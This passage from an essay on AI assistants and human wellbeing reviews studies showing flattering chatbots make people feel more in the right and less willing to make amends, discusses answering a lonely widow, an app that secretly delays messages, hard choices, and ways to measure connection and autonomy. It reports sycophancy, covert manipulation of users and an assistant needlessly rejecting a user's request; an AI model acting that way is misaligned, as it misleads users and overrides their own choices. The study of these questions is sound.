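The researchers then measured how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault and read a reply that either flattered or disagreed with them. In another, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a flattering or a candid chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the flattered participants differed from the others on seven-point scales.

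| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest when the quarrel was real, but people were still 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change. Using a machine-like tone or labelling the reply as AI-generated made no significant difference, so warning users that they are talking to software is unlikely to protect them.

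Everyone in the live experiment talked to a chatbot, so the gap may arise partly because the candid chatbot encouraged people to make peace. The researchers measured intentions, and people don't always do what they intend. It was also harder to tell who was at fault in the real quarrels. A woman who decides not to apologise to a bullying former boyfriend may be right, and a system that always pushed for reconciliation would harm her in a different way.

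The assistant doesn't need to push the user either way, but it should bring in the other person's side. In an exploratory analysis in a preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A flattered user then chooses without considering things she might have wanted to consider, even though going along with her choice can look like respect for her autonomy.

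Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. The word "dependence" in the title goes further than this evidence, because people can say after one session that they would use a model again without having come to rely on it. The ratings are still a problem for developers, because asking people which replies they like would reward flattery, even though asking them which posts they valued helped to correct for anger in feeds. A developer could learn more by asking the user a month later whether the advice had helped, when she would know whether she still had the friend.

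Many people report following personal advice from AI assistants. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% later reported having followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, and the figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet the paper reports no significant lasting benefit to wellbeing from these discussions compared with casual conversation.

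Two weeks may be too short for career advice to show benefits, and people may exaggerate how far they followed it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants who had earned a chance of winning £97 decided how much of it to give to charity. They preferred advice from an AI to advice from a person, but neither changed what they gave. This gives some reason for caution about self-reports, since people can like advice without changing their behaviour. If Luettgau and colleagues' participants did follow the advice, though, the assistant influenced many personal decisions but made few people's lives measurably better.

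### Answering a lonely user

Suppose Ruth, who is 70 and recently widowed, writes to an assistant at eleven at night. She can't bear the quiet house and asks it to stay and talk. She adds that she hasn't spoken to her daughter since they argued at the funeral, and that her daughter was cruel. The assistant could reply in at least three ways.

| Reply | Connection tonight | Human ties later | Ruth's own choice |
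|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that her daughter was cruel and promises never to let her down as people do | Probably strong | Makes it easier to leave the quarrel alone | Gives her one side of the quarrel and a reason to feel guilty about leaving |
| Explains that it is only software and urges her to ring her daughter | Weak, and she may feel rejected | Uncertain, since a late call after a quarrel could go badly | Refuses what she asked for |
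| Agrees to talk, asks about her husband, and later offers once to help with a message to her daughter | Probably strong | Makes contact easier if she wants it | Lets her pick the subject and decline the offer |

Ruth might rate the flattering reply highest that night, and an assistant trained on ratings or on the length of conversations would gradually learn to give replies like it. An assistant that sends her away treats human ties as the only connection that counts. It also assumes she would otherwise be talking to someone, when she would more likely be sitting alone.

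The last reply is better because it offers Ruth company tonight without conditions. The assistant might begin, "Of course we can keep talking. Would you like to tell me about him?" If feeling heard is what relieves loneliness, this should help as much as flattery does. When Ruth returns to the quarrel, the assistant can acknowledge that the words hurt and ask how the funeral was for her daughter, who had also just lost someone. That way it can bring in the daughter's side without telling Ruth she was wrong.

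The assistant should offer to help with a message only once, late in the conversation. If Ruth replies that she isn't ready, the assistant should drop it and go on talking about her husband. Repeating the offer every ten minutes would put pressure on her and might teach her to stop mentioning her daughter. She may have good reasons for keeping away that she hasn't shared.

Plans Ruth has made on other days also matter, as Sam's time limit did. If she said last week that she wanted to be asleep by midnight, a reminder at ten to twelve would serve her own plan; otherwise it would impose somebody else's idea of a proper bedtime. If she writes every night for months and mentions that she has stopped going to choir, the assistant could remark on this and ask whether she misses choir. That would require a memory of earlier conversations, which would also make the assistant feel more like a friend.

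Ruth's safety could override much of this. If she wrote that she didn't want to live without her husband, the assistant would have to ask directly about suicide and help her reach a person that night, even though she had asked only to talk.

None of the trials above tested a reply like this, so it is only a guess that one gentle offer leads to more calls to daughters than no offer or five. A developer could find out by randomly varying the offer and asking users a month later whom they had seen and whether they had felt pushed. The developer doesn't need an experiment to decide how the assistant should say goodbye. When Ruth writes that she is going to bed, it should wish her goodnight, even if a sadder reply would keep her up for another half hour.

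## Whether autonomy is a part of wellbeing or a limit on promoting it

An assistant that stops mentioning Ruth's estranged daughter when Ruth asks may leave her lonelier than one that keeps encouraging her to call. Someone might still think it should stop, for any of three reasons. The harm to Ruth's autonomy from pressing her might outweigh the connection she would gain from a phone call. A reconciliation she didn't want might do her no good. Or the decision might be hers to make, even if she makes it badly. Each reason reflects a different view of how autonomy relates to a person's good. These views often lead to the same advice, but they lead to different advice when software can help people without their knowledge.

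Suppose Daniel has withdrawn from his friends since losing his job. His messaging app can hold a message back for a few hours without showing the delay. Daniel ignores most invitations that arrive in the afternoon but accepts many that arrive at eleven at night, probably because he feels lonelier then. If the app holds invitations from his friends until eleven, he will see his friends three times a month instead of once. Nobody tells him about the delay, and he would reject it if he knew.

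Daniel wouldn't feel any loss of autonomy. Calvo, Peters and colleagues, in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, say that people use technology autonomously only if they feel willing and are neither pressured nor deceived. Daniel accepts the invitations willingly and feels no pressure, so only the deception counts against the delay. Calvo and colleagues add that a company compromises users' autonomy when it doesn't disclose how it uses their behaviour, especially if knowing might change their choices.

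### One good among several

Objective-list theorists such as Griffin count autonomy as one good among several. On this view, the delay gives Daniel more social connection and less autonomy, and it benefits him if the gain matters more than the loss. Two more evenings a month with friends could well matter more than a few late messages.

Critics can object that this makes it too easy to justify deceiving people. If two extra evenings don't outweigh the deception, perhaps five would, and the app's designers would decide that without consulting Daniel. A list theorist can reply that people often give up some freedom for company, for example by moving in with a partner. Deception can also do harm later, since Daniel may find out and start to distrust every late message.

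Neither reply is fully convincing. Someone who moves in with a partner makes the trade herself, whereas the app makes it for Daniel. The risk of discovery gives the designers a reason to hide the delay better as well as a reason to abandon it.

### A condition on other goods

Ronald Dworkin held that a good doesn't improve a person's life unless she endorses it. L. W. Sumner held that wellbeing is authentic happiness, which requires that a person's view of her life be informed and her own. For both philosophers, autonomy helps determine whether other things benefit a person.

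Whether the endorsement condition is met depends on what Daniel rejects. If he values his friends and objects only to software deciding when he hears from them, he endorses what he gains, so the evenings improve his life even though he would reject how the app arranged them. But if he has decided he wants a solitary year, the evenings add nothing to his life. The condition therefore protects people better from goods they don't want than from objectionable ways of providing them.

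The condition also seems wrong for people who can't see what is good for them. A woman with depression may think friendship is pointless, yet friends who keep calling may do her a lot of good. Defenders can amend the condition to require only that she would endorse friendship if she were well and fully informed. This is reasonable, but it lets outsiders decide what she "really" thinks.

A platform might use the same amendment to defend the delay, pointing out that Daniel is grateful for his evenings out. But the delay may have produced that gratitude. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in what people value from illegitimate ones. The platform could at least tell Daniel about the delay and see whether he is still grateful, though by then it would be too late to ask his permission.

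### A limit on what others may do

According to Calvo and colleagues, John Stuart Mill called self-determination "one of the central elements of well-being" but also thought people had a right to it, so others must not unduly interfere with their decisions. Someone can therefore count autonomy as a good and still deny that others may trade it away on a person's behalf.

Nozick called limits of this kind side constraints, meaning restrictions on how people may pursue any goal. If autonomy were only a goal, an app might be justified in deceiving Daniel to make ten other users more autonomous. A side constraint against deception rules this out, along with the delay, even if the delay would make Daniel's life go better.

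| View of autonomy | If Daniel values his friends | If Daniel wants a solitary year |
|---|---|---|
| One good among several | The delay benefits him if he gains more from connection than he loses in autonomy | The same test applies, though he will probably enjoy the evenings less |
| A condition on other goods | The evenings benefit him | The evenings don't benefit him |
| A limit on what others may do | The app must not use the delay | The app must not use the delay |

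One objection is that nobody could build an app within such a limit. Calvo and colleagues point out that most technologies are designed to influence behaviour, and a messaging app has to deliver messages at some time and in some order. The limit can also seem too strict if it leaves a man lonely for a year to spare him a delay he would never notice.

Defenders can answer that the limit covers deception and manipulation, not all influence. An app that delivers an invitation when a friend sends it deceives nobody. The app could also ask Daniel whether he wants his invitations held until the evening, and if he agreed, he would get the extra evenings without being deceived. The limit would then reduce connection only for people who would refuse and be worse off for it, which defenders have to accept. They can add that a platform is a poor judge of whether Daniel's refusal is a mistake, since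 it may earn more when he uses the app more.

Joseph Raz's view that autonomy needs worthwhile options complicates the case for leaving Daniel alone. Relationships are among those options. If his friends stop inviting him, he can choose only how to spend his evenings alone, and the lack of interference hardly makes him more autonomous. This claim is more modest than the relational claim that relationships form a person's values. It gives the platform a reason to help his friends stay in touch, even if he declines every invitation, but no reason to hide when the invitations arrived.

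Someone still has to judge which options are worthwhile, and designers may favour the ones they would choose themselves. But offering Daniel an option he can ignore is less intrusive than steering him towards it.

### Two lives that are hard to compare

People also have to weigh connection against autonomy in their own lives. Nadia can stay in her home town, near her sister and oldest friends, where her family expects her help most days. Or she can move to a city where she knows nobody but can spend her time as she likes. After months of thought, she finds neither life better.

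Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, but they use the word in two ways. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses it for things that no common unit can measure. Such things can still be easy to compare. No unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more to someone's wellbeing. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the word for options that are not equal, though neither is better than the other. Nadia's two lives may be incommensurable in this stronger sense.

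The small-improvement argument is a test of whether the two lives are equally good. Suppose Nadia's family agrees to leave her Wednesdays free, which makes staying better than it was. If staying and moving had been exactly equal, staying would now be better than moving. But Nadia still doesn't find staying better. It seems to follow that the two lives weren't equal. Since neither was better than the other, none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

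The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that, besides being better, worse or equally good, one option can be "on a par" with another. This can happen when the two are good in very different ways but about as good overall. Their values differ, but the difference doesn't favour either one.

Single scores can't represent two options as being on a par. Suppose options on a par get the same score, and staying scores 70. Moving is on a par with staying, so it also scores 70. Staying with free Wednesdays is on a par with moving, so it scores 70 too. But staying with free Wednesdays is better than staying without them, so it should score more than 70.

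Chang distinguishes parity from incomparability, in which no comparison holds. She argues that people often make hard choices rationally, which they couldn't do if the options were incomparable. If Nadia's two lives were equal, she could reasonably flip a coin. If they are on a par, Chang thinks she can commit herself to something one of them offers, such as being near her sister, and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Chang thinks she could also rationally drift into whichever life takes less effort.

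Chang reports that Raz thinks people can choose rationally even between incomparable options, because wanting one of them can be enough. She replies that he either counts the desire twice or changes what the choice is about. A sceptic might similarly ask Chang how committing to a life near one's sister differs from wanting it very much. She answers that a commitment is an act of will that creates a new reason, while a desire is something a person already has.

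### Whether Nadia merely doesn't know

A simpler explanation is that one life is better and Nadia doesn't know which. Someone who lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier probably still won't be able to tell after adding a pair of socks to one, even though one may be heavier. Similarly, free Wednesdays may fail to settle Nadia's choice only because her judgement isn't precise enough.

Chang responds with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. She is the authority on how they taste to her now, so she seems to have missed nothing. Chang adds that people can be certain enough that neither option is better to act on that judgement, just as they can be certain enough that they turned off the kitchen lights to not go back and check.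 Wang argues that some choices would stay hard even with accurate predictions, because the difficulty is in weighing such different values.

The dessert example is fairly persuasive, but Nadia can't sample ten years in the city. Even if she could, there might be a correct way to weigh her sister's company against her own freedom that she hasn't found. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers think hard choices are always a matter of ignorance.

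Other philosophers appeal to vagueness. "Better" may lack a sharp boundary, as "bald" does, so that it is unsettled whether moving is better. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument doesn't rule this out, so she argues against it separately. In *Hard Choices*, she says that if the matter were merely unsettled, Nadia could reasonably settle it arbitrarily, which wouldn't explain why the choice is so hard. Vagueness also threatens Chang's chaining argument, which is meant to show that options like Nadia's can be compared at all. Chang starts with two clearly comparable options and changes one in small steps until the pair is as hard to compare as Nadia's. She claims that no single small step could make comparison impossible. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is also vague. The argument then resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems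 to stop a heap from being a heap, even though removing enough grains does.

If Nadia doesn't know which life is better, a month in the city or evidence about people who made similar moves might help her find out. But if the two lives are on a par, more evidence won't show that one is better unless it changes her view of what each life would be like.

### How software could recognise a hard choice

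Most optimising software can't represent Nadia's situation. As Wang explains, a system that adds weighted scores always ranks one option above the other or scores them as equal. Software can instead look for the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no facet can be improved without worsening another. This method would keep both of Nadia's lives, but it would also keep an option that was slightly better on one facet and disastrous on another, so two options can both be on the frontier without the choice between them being hard.

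A chatbot can tell Nadia that her choice is hard. Wang thinks it does so by predicting text, without weighing her options itself.

Wang suggests giving a system several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the facets. If the same option scores highest under every set, the system recommends it. If the highest-scoring option changes from set to set, the choice is hard. The table below gives invented scores for Nadia's options. Each total is the connection score times the weight shown, plus the autonomy score times one minus that weight, so staying scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 in the first column of totals.

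| Option | Connection, autonomy | Connection weight 0.4 | Connection weight 0.5 | Connection weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 4, 8 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 5.60 |
| Staying | 8, 4 | 5.60 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| Staying, Wednesdays free | 8, 4.5 | 5.90 | 6.25 | 6.60 |
| Staying, most days free | 8, 6 | 6.80 | 7.00 | 7.20 |

A system that used only the middle weight would rate staying and moving as equal, but would recommend staying if Nadia had her Wednesdays free. With all three weights, free Wednesdays wouldn't be enough for it to recommend staying, but having most days free would, because staying would then be better on every weighting. Using all three weights therefore reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

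Wang hasn't tested the proposal, and somebody would still have to decide which weights are reasonable. If a connection weight of 0.2 were also allowed, moving would score 7.2 and staying with most days free 6.4, making the choice hard again. When different weights give different rankings, it's also unclear whether neither life is better or the designers just don't know the right weight.

### What to do when neither option is better

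Wang considers three ways for a system to handle a hard choice: leave it to a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve it by revising its own objectives. Wang argues that AI agents can't yet revise their objectives as people do, and that letting them try could lead them to pursue goals people don't share. It would also be odd for the system to decide how Nadia should live by changing its own priorities.

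Picking at random is quick and suits small choices. If a quiz with friends and a solitary walk are on a par for Saturday, an app that has to list one first can toss a virtual coin. A fixed rule that always put the quiz first would be worse, because across thousands of users it would push people towards company even though nobody had judged company to be better for them.

A series of arbitrary choices can leave someone worse off, even if each one seems acceptable. Suppose an assistant first plans for Nadia to stay where she lives and have Wednesdays free. It switches to a plan for her to move, because neither option is better. It then switches to a plan for her to stay without free Wednesdays, because that is no worse than moving. The final plan is the same as the first, except that Nadia has lost her free Wednesdays.

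Decision theorists call a sequence of trades that leads to a sure loss a money pump. Some use money pumps to argue that a rational agent must have complete preferences, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this conclusion. They draw on work by Thornley to point out that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. To follow this rule, Nadia's assistant would have to remember that it had given up a plan with free Wednesdays and refuse the second switch.

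This shows only that incomplete preferences needn't be irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give a reason to build them into AI systems. They cite evidence that people's preferences have gaps, and warn that a system without such gaps might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they have decided what they want. They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

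For choices like Nadia's, they think a good assistant should help her make an informed decision without taking a side or pretending to know which option is better. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes technology that helps people decide which career to follow or whether to marry, but Wang reports that Chang wants people to make the hard choices themselves.

If neither life is better for Nadia, letting her choose doesn't reduce her wellbeing. Paternalists usually argue that the option they favour would be better for the person, and here neither option is. The same reasoning counts against the delay in Daniel's app if a quiet year and a sociable one are on a par for him, but not if he is plainly miserable alone.

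Leaving choices to people isn't always practical. Wang notes that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to the driver, and a feed can't ask users before placing each post. Wang also objects that the ideal of a good assistant can itself create hard choices. In Daniel's case, an assistant should both care for him and respect his decisions, and neither duty may clearly outweigh the other. People could settle some of these conflicts in advance, for example by agreeing that assistants must not deceive users for their own good.

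Developers who want an assistant to recognise hard choices also need training data that include them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual method, in which people must say which of two options they prefer. They can't answer that the options are incomparable, so the data contain a preference even where the person had none.

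Wang doubts that adding such an answer would be enough, because few people can reliably tell incomparability from uncertainty or indifference. A developer could instead improve one option slightly and ask again. If people still had no preference, they probably hadn't considered the original options exactly equal, though they might just be unsure which was better.

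## Measuring connection and autonomy and estimating how much each matters

An adviser can help Nadia think about her two possible lives without putting a number on either. But software that promotes connection and autonomy for millions of people has to measure both in some way, and a designer who combines them in one score must also decide how much weight to give each. The best measures come from asking people, but platforms mostly have records of what people did.

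### What questionnaires ask

Psychologists measure basic needs by asking people how far they agree with short statements. For autonomy, people might rate whether they have a real choice in what they do, which indicates satisfaction, and whether they feel forced to do things, which indicates frustration. For relatedness, they might rate whether they feel close to people who matter to them and whether others keep them at a distance. Loneliness questionnaires ask how often someone lacks company, feels left out or feels isolated.

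Asking about satisfaction and frustration separately helps distinguish people in different situations. A night guard may report little choice but no pressure, while a manager who is always on call may report plenty of both. If the questionnaire asked only about choice, the manager would seem to have no problem. Asking only about closeness can likewise miss loneliness, as with the people who felt close to a chatbot but were about as lonely as everyone else.

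General wellbeing questionnaires may have only one item for each facet. In the Pemberton Happiness Index, which *Construction and validation of a measure of integrative well-being in seven languages* reproduces, people rate 11 statements from 0 to 10. One is "I feel very connected to the people around me", and another is "I think that I can be myself on the important things". The second comes close to autonomy but doesn't mention pressure. Someone who answers 10 for connection and 4 for being herself would have the same total as someone who answers 7 for both, so anyone studying a trade-off has to analyse the two answers separately.

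None of these questions mentions technology. The METUX model, which design researchers based on self-determination theory, asks about the same needs at several levels, including the interface, the task, the behaviour and the person's life. For Priya and her messaging app, the questions might be:

| Level | Question about autonomy | Question about connection |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can she easily turn off read receipts? | Do the controls make it easy to find her friends? |
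| Task | Does she feel free to answer a message in her own way? | Does answering make her feel closer to the sender? |
| Behaviour | Does she keep in touch because she wants to? | Does keeping in touch this way strengthen her friendships? |
| Life | Do her evenings feel like her own? | Does she have people she can count on? |

The answers can differ between levels. A switch for read receipts may give Priya more control over the interface while her friends still expect an answer by midnight. Sam's time limit may frustrate him when it closes the group chat but give him back the evening he wanted. A company that tested only its interface would overrate the switch and underrate the time limit.

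The questions about a person's life matter most, but an app is only a small part of that life, so the answers may change for other reasons. Van der Maden and colleagues give the example of a teenager whose eating habits change, perhaps because of what she sees on Instagram or perhaps because of a breakup. A company can separate a feature's effect from other causes by giving the feature to randomly chosen users and comparing their answers with everyone else's, but this shows only the average effect, not the effect on any one teenager.

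### What a record of behaviour leaves out

Platforms rely on behaviour partly because users would soon tire of constant questions. Van der Maden and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to turn interviews and small surveys into a number that software can optimise, and that research on whether behaviour can replace people's own reports is limited and inconclusive. Companies also have commercial reasons not to ask, since a study that found harm could bring bad publicity and the financial return from improving users' wellbeing is unclear.

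Behavioural records seem likely to favour connection over autonomy. They capture a person's replies, but they don't distinguish a free decision to stop from a loss of interest, because both appear only as an end to use. This argument is only partly right, as two hypothetical evenings show.

| | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| What Leila does | Stays in a group chat because leaving would seem rude | Reads two messages, closes the app as planned and has dinner with her sister |
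| Minutes recorded | 50 | 5 |
| Replies recorded | 14 | 0 |
| What she would say about connection | Little | A lot |
| What she would say about autonomy | Little | A lot |

The record makes Tuesday look better, though Wednesday was better for both connection and autonomy. It includes neither her dinner nor her decision to stop. Records of behaviour are therefore biased towards contact inside the product, and they favour connection only to the extent that this contact makes people feel closer. Facebook's points for comments had the same weakness.

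Some free decisions leave a record if the product gives people a way to express them, such as muting conversations, turning off notifications or setting time limits. A platform could measure how often people stop within a limit they chose. If Sam kept to his limit on five evenings out of seven, he would score 71%. This is a better proxy for autonomy than time spent, but it leaves out people who never set a limit, and a company could raise scores by suggesting a four-hour limit.

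### Satisfaction and regret

Satisfaction surveys include the user's own judgement. YouTube uses measures of satisfaction as well as behaviour, but van der Maden and colleagues point out that no one has publicly assessed how this affects broader parts of wellbeing, such as social connectedness.

Survey results depend a lot on how much of an experience each question covers. A viewer might be satisfied with each of six videos and still wish she had stopped after two and phoned a friend. If the platform asks about one video at a time, it will learn that she likes the videos and show her more. Asking whether she would rather have spent the whole evening differently could reveal her regret.

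Regret is still an imperfect sign of lost autonomy. Someone can freely choose to go to a party and regret it after catching a cold there. Daniel, whose app secretly delayed his invitations, might have no regrets. A designer who wants to measure autonomy has to ask people whether they felt free to choose, as well as whether they are glad of the result.

Software can also estimate regret without asking. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a system that suggests places to go and may suggest nothing. It estimates the benefit of an outing minus the cost of getting there, and they call the result net utility. Regret is the gap between the best available option and the one the system recommends:

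regret = net utility of the best option − net utility of the recommended option

Two proposed tests could determine when the system suggests an outing. The first requires a high enough probability that the outing will be worth the journey, and the second requires expected regret to be low enough.

Suppose an app is deciding whether to suggest a pub quiz to Leila. She has a 60% chance of enjoying it, for a net utility of 6, and a 40% chance of finding it dull, for a net utility of −1 after the bus fare. A quiet evening at home is worth 3. The quiz therefore has a 60% chance of being better than staying home, so it passes the first test if the required probability is 50% but fails if it is 80%. Its expected regret is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (3 − (−1)) = 1.6, so if the limit is 1, the app doesn't suggest the quiz.

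A system that can stay silent is better for autonomy than an ordinary recommender, which always suggests something. But silence can carry more expected regret than a suggestion. If Leila stays at home, she has a 60% chance of missing an evening worth 3 points more, so her expected regret is 1.8, slightly higher than for the quiz. The app would therefore have to compare the quiz with what she would do otherwise, as well as with a fixed tolerance.

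Uğurel and Yabe also describe regret as a comparison with what the user would have chosen independently, but their formula uses the best available option instead. People don't always find the best option on their own, so the formula can overstate how much worse off a recommendation leaves them. It also has no separate term for whether the choice was Leila's. Uğurel and Yabe evaluate their tests on simulated travellers because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the suggestion.

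### Feeds that change in hours and wellbeing that changes in months

Even with a perfect questionnaire, answers would arrive too slowly for most software. Adults in Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, answer this question once a year: "All in all, how satisfied are you with your life at the moment?" A feed that adjusted itself every six hours would change 1,460 times between answers.

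Asking people more often helps only up to a point, because answers about feelings are about as unstable as the life-satisfaction answers mentioned earlier. The same German survey asks how often people have felt angry, worried, happy or sad over the past four weeks. According to *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany*, when a small sample answered again four to seven weeks later, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54, though some of the difference presumably reflects real changes in mood.

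Managers have a similar problem. Van der Maden and colleagues warn that a company that reports results every quarter may disband a wellbeing team before its work can show any effect. They suggest measures that change faster than life satisfaction but reflect more than clicks. Netflix, for example, could ask viewers how watching affects their sleep and long-term goals.

A platform could also use slow measures to check fast ones. It could randomly assign people to different feeds for six months, ask about their friendships and sense of choice at the end, and see which early signals predicted the answers. It would need roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which is about the extra gain from five more weeks off Facebook or Instagram. A large platform could easily do this, but the experiment wouldn't show what is good for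 Leila in particular. The signals may also stop predicting the answers once the feed starts to maximise them, so the platform would have to repeat the check.

### Weights from choices between lives

Measures alone can't show how many points of connection are worth a point of autonomy. One way to estimate this is to ask people to choose. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics for *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014). They then gave more than 4,600 Americans a series of choices between two options that would affect the next four years.

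The options in each choice differed in two, three, four or six randomly chosen aspects. One option might be "much higher" on the quality of family relationships and the other "slightly higher" on freedom of choice, with everything else equal. Respondents said which option they preferred and how strongly. From thousands of such choices, a regression can estimate how much each aspect affects people's preferences, and those estimates are the weights.

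Suppose the weights are 0.36 for family relationships and 0.33 for freedom. The regression counts "much higher" as 1 and "slightly higher" as 0.75. The predicted preference is then 0.36 × 1 − 0.33 × 0.75 = 0.11 in favour of better relationships, which is slight because the strongest possible preference is 1.

In respondents' choices about their own lives, the quality of family relationships ranked fifth and freedom of choice ninth. The overall wellbeing of respondents and their families ranked first, with a weight of 0.46. Although relationships and freedom are four places apart, the weight for relationships is at most about a quarter larger, because both weights lie between those of the fourth-ranked aspect (0.40) and the tenth (0.32).

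When respondents instead voted on policies that would affect everyone in the country, freedom of choice came first. Someone may accept less freedom for the sake of her own family but not want a government to make that trade for others. A platform's ranking resembles a policy in that it affects millions of people at once, so a designer could reasonably consider both sets of weights.

The weights show what people care about more clearly than how much of one thing they would give up for another. Benjamin and colleagues estimated the value of 0.75 for "slightly higher" from the answers, so a slight improvement swayed people three quarters as much as a large one. Respondents seem to have paid more attention to which option was better on an aspect than to how much better it was. Nobody can apply these weights directly to a feature that raises connection by 2 points and lowers autonomy by 1, because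 "much higher" doesn't correspond to a specific number of points on any questionnaire.

People asked to compare described lives may also express their ideals. Power over others, social status and high relative income had the lowest weights, which were negative or close to zero, though much other evidence suggests that people care about status a good deal. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents answered according to the preferences they would like to have, and add that these may be a better guide to welfare than the preferences people act on. This is an advantage when measuring autonomy, because autonomy concerns the values people endorse. But people can still mispredict how a life would feel. Someone who has never lived far from her family, for example, may sincerely prefer the freer life and then be miserable in it.

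The weights also apply only to small changes from a person's present situation. Suppose wellbeing is the sum of the square roots of connection and autonomy, and a user has 4 units of each. A small increase in either adds the same amount to her wellbeing, so the two get equal weights. If software then raises her connection to 9 and cuts her autonomy to 0, the weighted total rises from 4 + 4 = 8 to 9 + 0 = 9, but her wellbeing falls from 2 + 2 = 4 to 3 + 0 = 3.

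Benjamin and colleagues show that when people prefer balanced combinations to extreme ones, a fall in the total reliably means that the person is worse off, however large the change, but a rise may not mean that she is better off. An optimiser tries to raise the total, so it would need new weights as people's lives changed.

### Weights from life satisfaction and from direct ratings

Economists can also get weights without asking anyone to choose. They record people's life satisfaction along with their circumstances, and estimate how much each circumstance predicts. *The value of health* does this for income and health with an equation of this form:

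life satisfaction = constant + a × log(income) + b × health + effects of other characteristics + error

The ratio of b to a is the amount of extra income that would make up for poor health. A researcher could replace income and health with connection and autonomy to estimate how much extra connection would make up for a lost point of autonomy.

This method uses data on people's actual lives, so they don't have to guess about lives they haven't led. But a good mood can affect their answers, as in the earlier studies of the two needs. The weights also depend on which factors the researcher includes. *Analyzing the Effect of Factors on Individuals' Subjective Well-Being*, a Turkish study, found that satisfaction with marriage, social life and relationships, among other things, was associated with higher wellbeing. Autonomy isn't among the factors it lists. A regression that leaves out autonomy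 can't estimate its weight, and the weight for relationships may include part of autonomy's effect.

Any such regression also treats life satisfaction as what matters. This assumes that people's answers reflect how they really judge their lives, as *A multidimensional understanding of prosperity and well-being at country level* points out, and that their judgement covers everything that is good for them. The choice study gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. Life satisfaction was one of the aspects that could differ between options, and it ranked eleventh, just below freedom of choice. If respondents cared about freedom only because it made them more satisfied, they should have been indifferent to it when both options offered the same satisfaction.

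A defender of life satisfaction can reply that respondents probably didn't hold satisfaction fixed. They may have assumed that a life with more freedom would also be more satisfying. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to hold other things equal, especially when an aspect is broad. The result is suggestive, but it can't settle a dispute between hedonists, desire theorists and pluralists.

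A third method is to ask people directly how important each facet is. The OECD's Better Life Index, an online tool for comparing countries, lets visitors set their own weights for topics such as health, housing and community. This is easy to understand and allows for differences between people. But visitors can rate everything as very important because they don't have to give anything up, and they may not resemble people who don't visit the site.

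| Method | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between lives | Choose between options that differ in several aspects | People may misjudge lives they haven't led |
| Life-satisfaction regression | Rate their satisfaction and report their circumstances | Assumes that satisfaction is what matters |
| Direct ratings | Say how important each facet is | Nothing forces them to make a trade-off |

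People also use scales differently, which affects all three methods. One person rates a good friendship 7 out of 10 and another rates the same friendship 9. Someone who never gives extreme answers will seem to care less about everything.

Averaging weights across users can also hide harm to some of them. Suppose half of a platform's users give connection a weight of 0.8 and autonomy 0.2, and the other half do the opposite. The average weight is 0.5 for each, so the earlier messaging feature scores a gain of 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. But by their own weights, the first half gain 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 points, while the second half lose 0.4 points (0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4). A system that used the average weights would recommend the feature to everyone, including the half it harms.

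Benjamin and colleagues pooled all their respondents' choices for their main results, but advise governments not to do the same. A later paper, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), suggests they are right. It found that preferences varied a lot within demographic groups but not between them, so a designer couldn't account for the differences by using one set of weights for young women and another for older men. How well people were already doing explained a significant part of the variation, which is another reason to update the weights as people's lives change.

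*What Do People Want?* asked each participant to make hundreds of choices. One version reports over a million choices from 3,358 people, or about 300 each, and another reports over half a million from 896. Family wellbeing, financial security and health had the largest weights in the version with more participants. It may be practical to ask paid participants this many questions, but few people would answer 300 before using a messaging app.

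### Testing chatbots on simulated users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) assesses how chatbots behave instead of using questionnaires. Its 809 criteria come from 26 sets of tests, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. A chatbot passes some criteria by showing desirable behaviour, such as encouraging healthy human relationships, and others by avoiding undesirable behaviour, such as making value judgements on the user's behalf.

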